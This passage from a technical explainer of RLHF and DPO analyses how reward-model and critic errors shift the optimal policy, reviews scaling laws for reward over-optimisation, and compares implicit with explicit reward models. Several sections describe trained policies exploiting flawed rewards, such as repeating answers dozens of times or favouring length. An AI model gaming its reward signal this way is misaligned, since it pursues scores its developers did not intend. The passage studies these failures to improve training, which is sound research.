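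The comparison with a weak reward model somewhat favours online DPO, because the analysis gives it labels that follow the true preferences, while RLHF has to use its learned reward model. A developer who has only a fixed set of human comparisons would also need a learned model to label new pairs for online DPO, and those labels would contain that model's errors.

Shi and colleagues also use their framework to explain earlier results, attributing PPO's success in the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues to good reward signals, and DPO's success in its original paper to a weak reward model. These explanations are plausible, but a framework in which either method can win can explain almost any result after the fact. To predict which method will win, developers would need to measure the reward model's quality before training, and the RewardBench results for Tülu 2 suggest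 that accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor guide.

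## What happens when the reward model or the critic is wrong

An error in the reward model changes which policy is optimal. An error in the critic adds only noise to the policy update if PPO uses the critic just as a baseline, but it can also bias the update if PPO bootstraps from the critic's predictions.

### The same error in two places

Suppose the reward model's score contains an error ε(x, y), and the critic's prediction for the prompt contains an error e(x). If the responses come from the current policy, the average policy-gradient update is the correct update plus

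E[ε(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)] − e(x) · E[∇log π(y | x)]

As with any baseline, the critic's term is zero, because E[∇log π(y | x)] = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

The term due to the reward model's error generally disappears only if the error is the same for every response to the prompt, as when the reward's zero point shifts.

In the three-response example, a critic that predicts 5 for the prompt instead of 0.7 leaves the average update to C's number at 0.26 but raises the standard deviation from 0.40 to 1.33. A reward model that gives A a score of 3 instead of 0 does far more damage. It multiplies A's odds against the other responses under the optimal policy by exp(3 / β). When β is 1, this factor is 20, and the policy answers A 81% of the time and earns a true average reward of 0.31, less than the 0.7 the untrained reference model earns. A weaker penalty makes the problem worse, since an error of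 0.3 has the same effect on A's odds when β is 0.1.

Bootstrapping lets the critic's errors bias the policy update, however many responses the policy samples. In generalised advantage estimation, an error e in the prediction k tokens later adds (1 − λ) · λ^(k−1) · e to a token's advantage. Suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.7 for the prompt but predicts −0.5 after the opening token that B and C share, where the true value is 1.4. The average advantage of that token is then −1.2 + 1.9λ. At λ = 1 this is the correct 0.7. At λ = 0 it is −1.2, lower than the −0.7 for A's opening token, so training moves the policy towards A, the worst response. The same happens at any λ below 0.26.

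A critic's bias can fade with retraining, but a frozen reward model's errors remain while optimisation pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses.

| What is wrong | Average update | Lasting effect in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scores, by the same amount for every response to a prompt | Unchanged | None |
| Reward scores, by different amounts | Changed | A different optimal policy |
| Critic, used only as an on-policy baseline | Unchanged but noisier | None, though learning is slower |
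| Critic, used for bootstrapping | Changed | Fades if further training corrects the critic |
| Value in DRO, with off-policy data | Changed | A compromise that depends on the dataset |

Freezing a critic and using it as the reward turns its errors into reward errors (second row of the table). Such errors led the policy trained against RFPO's continuous score to repeat its answer dozens of times.

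### Over-optimisation with an explicit reward model

Researchers need to know the true reward to measure how much damage a wrong reward model does. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against these. They then used the gold model's scores to check whether the responses had really improved.

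They optimised against the smaller models in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n selection. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score's gain fitted these curves, where a and b are constants for each reward model and optimisation method:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
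|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a / (2b) | exp(a / b − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

The last two rows follow from the first by calculus. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6, and it then successfully predicted the results for n up to 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near zero divergence, because its slope at zero is infinite.

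The two columns do not show which method is safer. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but a policy can move a long way from its starting point in directions unrelated to reward. KL divergence is therefore a reliable measure of optimisation only within one method. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the smaller reward model, PPO eventually reached a higher gold score.

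Random errors explain only part of the pattern. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting responses with high scores then selects partly for noise, and the expected gain in true reward is

(variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise) × gain in score

If the true reward and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, half the apparent gain is real, and the true reward never falls, however hard the policy optimises. Such error can't explain why the true reward eventually declines in experiments, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

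The decline shrank smoothly as reward models got larger. More data also helped, but reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. A larger policy gained less from training because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

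Adding standard RLHF's KL penalty to PPO raised the smaller reward model's score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, much as stopping early would. If this holds generally, it limits how far the policy moves but doesn't produce a better policy at that distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may depend on their training settings.

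New labels are a more promising remedy. If developers divide the same distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the experiments tested neither assumption. The whole set-up also excludes errors caused by differences between the labels people give and what they want.

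### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they argue that the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

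Both halves of the formula come from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The limit on divergence restricts how strongly a policy can favour good responses. For any t > 0, the gain is at most K / t + tσ² / 2, and the t that minimises this bound gives σ√(2K). The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Even a policy that always picked the best of those would gain at most about σ√(2 log(2M)), because the maximum of many normal variables grows this slowly.

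The practical advice is to let the KL divergence K grow with log M, where M is the size of the dataset. Doubling the data then allows only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence. The largest dataset in the experiments is 500 times the size of the smallest, but its √(log M) is only 40% higher.

These datasets contained 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them and measured the highest true reward that best-of-n reached on new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

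This is strong evidence of diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the same reward model, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the square root of log M. The formula fitted better than log M by a statistically significant margin only for the larger reward models. The datasets grew by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results don't show what happens when developers collect more comparisons per prompt.

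The theory also does little to explain why performance falls after the peak. In the proof, the reward model gives each response its expected true reward, given the comparisons. The average score under any policy then equals the average true reward, so further optimisation can stop raising the true reward but cannot lower it. The decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments requires a reward model that gives some responses scores that the comparisons don't justify. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an approximation to the optimal RLHF policy that reweights sampled responses, but left policy training to future work.

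### Over-optimisation without a reward model

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they asked whether a slight fall in performance late in training was over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a later study by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), suggests that it could have been. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which replaces DPO's loss with one that stops changing once the implicit gap reaches a fixed size. They tried seven values of β for each combination of loss and model, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

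With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Runs with weak penalties often peaked a quarter of the way through the training data and then got worse, so even a single pass can be too long. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. This is evidence that IPO's finite target helps, even though IPO usually had lower win rates than DPO in the benchmark comparisons of margin methods.

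Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well. The similar curves therefore don't show that DPO and PPO fail for the same reason.

PPO fails when the reward model gives high scores to bad responses that the policy generates. Offline DPO never scores new responses, so nothing corrects the policy when it starts to favour a bad one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues show this with a small tree of possible token sequences and one preference pair. They fine-tuned a small network on the chosen sequence, then trained it with each of the three losses. In every case, both the chosen and rejected sequences became less likely, and a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data.

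However, the chosen responses can become less probable without the policy getting worse. If developers first fine-tuned the reference model on those responses, the average of log(π / π_ref) over them is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and has to become negative as the policy changes. In the summarisation experiments, win rates improved at first as this average fell and declined only later, so a developer can't use the fall alone to decide when to stop training.

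Length explains only part of the decline. The implicit reward depended most strongly on length in the smallest model and in runs with a strong penalty. Correcting for length improved results at some distances from the reference model, but over-optimisation remained and may have worsened. The policy can still exploit other features after one simple feature is removed from the reward.

### Which kind of reward model generalises better

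Developers can also score new responses with the implicit reward of a DPO policy instead of training a separate reward model. The better choice depends on how well each kind of reward works on text outside its training data.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models on the same preferences. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, so there was no real difference. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward model's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

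A difference of a few points can matter over repeated rounds of training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Google's Gemma 2B, with new prompts. After ordinary DPO, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1%. Labelling the new pairs with an explicit reward model raised this to 13.9%, and using the DPO policy's implicit reward instead raised it to 11.1%. The experiment covers only one small model, but it tests the rewards on the task that matters, judging responses from a changing policy.

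*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* traces the implicit reward's reliance on particular tokens to the way it learns from a pair. If the network's internal representations stay fixed, one update to an explicit reward model changes the score of a new response in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is the representation of a prompt and its response. A paraphrase of the chosen response usually has a similar representation, so its score rises too. An implicit reward can change only through token probabilities, and at each position these sum to one. Making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, even though the two mean the same. The study proves an extreme version for one-token responses and fixed representations, in which the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens missing from the training data, however long training lasts.

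An experiment came out even worse than 50%. The researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%. With only eight responses to learn from, this test exaggerates the problem, but larger tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters show the same weakness:

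| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same dataset, new examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset, new examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
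| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models do clearly worse in the third row, and the study does not explain why. An explicit reward model is therefore not always the better choice for a new subject. But policy training mostly changes the responses and leaves the range of subjects much the same, so the rows on new wording are more relevant. Lin and colleagues also tested a change in responses separately, keeping the same prompts but using responses from newer models, and again found the explicit reward more accurate.

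These results also test the idea that an implicit reward is less accurate because its model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. The model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ / β). If that probability starts at one in a trillion, it can rise a thousandfold and still be negligible. In a test on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, the implicit models judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly but produced no valid routes. Swamy and colleagues argue that the difficulty of generation explains why DPO policies write worse responses than PPO policies. That may still be true, but the difficulty of generation doesn't explain why DPO's implicit rewards rank responses less accurately.

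### Why ranking accuracy is not enough

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the optimal policy also depends on the gaps between them. We can compare three reward models on the example, with β = 1. The second ranks every pair correctly but gives all responses nearly the same score. The third wrongly ranks A above B.

| Scores of A, B and C | Pairs ranked correctly | Optimal probability of C | True average reward |
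|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.529 | 1.350 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 3 of 3 | 0.203 | 0.706 |
| 0.5, 0, 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.568 | 1.251 |

The less accurate reward model leads to a much better policy. It ranks two poor responses in the wrong order, but it scores the best response well above the others.

Small gaps also slow down training. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of the average policy-gradient update, leaving out the penalty, is at most

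(standard deviation of the scores) × √(E[‖∇log π(y | x)‖²])

Both factors are measured on responses from the current policy. If the reward model gives those responses nearly equal scores, the update is small even when the policy is far from optimal. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* summarises earlier work by Razin and others, which proved that low reward variance makes the objective nearly flat and so hinders policy-gradient training. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another, because the variance depends on which responses the policy writes.

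If all the gaps are too small by the same factor, developers can rescale the scores or lower β. Rescaling helps less when the reward model gives clearly different scores to responses in a test set but not to those from the current policy, because the remaining differences may be mostly noise. Explicit reward models also seem to have an advantage here. In the tests on UltraFeedback, the average score gap between two responses, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones.

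Reward models may also fail to show how strong a preference is. When Qin and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the strength of preferences in Anthropic's comparisons, the grades were well spread out, but the gaps between the reward models' scores for the two responses clustered near zero. Training a reward model with margins based on these grades raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point. Given the table above, accuracy may be the wrong measure of the benefit of margins.

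Experiments with policies confirm that ranking accuracy is a weak guide to policy quality. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO tests, a much higher RewardBench score came with a slightly worse policy. For preference losses, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relation between how often the implicit reward ranked pairs correctly and the policy's win rate. IPO showed a relation across model sizes, because larger models did better on both measures, but not within any one size. The training loss was no better as a guide. Accuracy and training loss are both measured on responses from the dataset, while the win rate depends on responses the policy generates.

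A better measure might be the loss on held-out comparisons, which, unlike accuracy, takes the size of the gaps into account and penalises confident mistakes more than less confident ones. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that explicit reward models with the same loss withstand best-of-n optimisation about equally well, whatever their size and training data. But the loss still measures performance on a fixed set of responses, so it can miss errors that appear only after the policy changes.

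### Adding optimism or pessimism to the reward

If developers can't tell in advance which scores are wrong, they can choose whether to err towards high or low scores. Optimism makes sense when people or a judge will label new responses, because the policy tries responses that might be good and the new labels expose the mistakes. With a fixed dataset, pessimism is safer because there are no new labels to correct an overestimate.

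Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, build this choice into the DPO loss without estimating how uncertain each score is. Their method, VPO, starts from the usual Bradley-Terry loss for a reward function. It then favours reward functions with a high average soft value online and a low one offline. A high value means that the policy that optimises the reward function would achieve a large gain.

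This needs a fixed zero point, which the labels don't determine. VPO therefore requires rewards to average zero over responses from a chosen calibration policy, π_cal. In the equation behind DPO, the reward is the implicit reward plus the soft value. Averaged over prompts and calibration responses, the reward is zero, so

average soft value = −β · E_cal[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

In the example, with the reference model as the calibration policy, the rewards become −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. The soft value falls from 1.027 to 0.327, which is also what the formula gives. Since π_ref is fixed, VPO needs only one extra term:

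VPO loss = DPO loss ± αβ · E_cal[log π(y | x)]

The sign is plus online, which lowers the probability of calibration responses, and minus offline, which raises it, while α sets the strength. The method adjusts a value without requiring anyone to compute a partition function or train a value network.

Suppose the dataset has only one label, C over B, and β is 1. Plain DPO has no unique optimum here, but offline VPO does when α is 1 and the reference model is the calibration policy. At that optimum, the probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.122 for B and 0.378 for C. With this calibration policy, VPO's extra term is the KL(π_ref ‖ π) penalty from pessimistic distillation. VPO therefore gives a second justification for a loss that Fisch and colleagues had already tested without finding an advantage over distillation. If the calibration policy imitates the chosen responses instead, the loss is close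 to DPO with supervised fine-tuning added, which other researchers had proposed to keep those responses likely.

In the online version, the loss has no minimum if the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. In the same example, no label involves A, so training can lower the extra term without limit by pushing the probability of A towards zero. The policy then avoids a response nobody has judged instead of trying it.

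Cen and colleagues avoid this in their proof by assuming that the reward is a linear function of d features and that its parameters have a length of at most C. They then bound the regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows no faster than

exp(2C + C / β) · √(κdT)

where κ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the calibration policy to that under the reference model. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1 / √T, the usual rate for methods that estimate uncertainty explicitly. The constant in front is much less reassuring. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is about 163,000, so for a weak penalty the bound guarantees nothing at realistic numbers of rounds. Cen and colleagues do report improvements on summarisation, science questions and chat benchmarks, and for language models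 those experiments are better evidence than the theorem.
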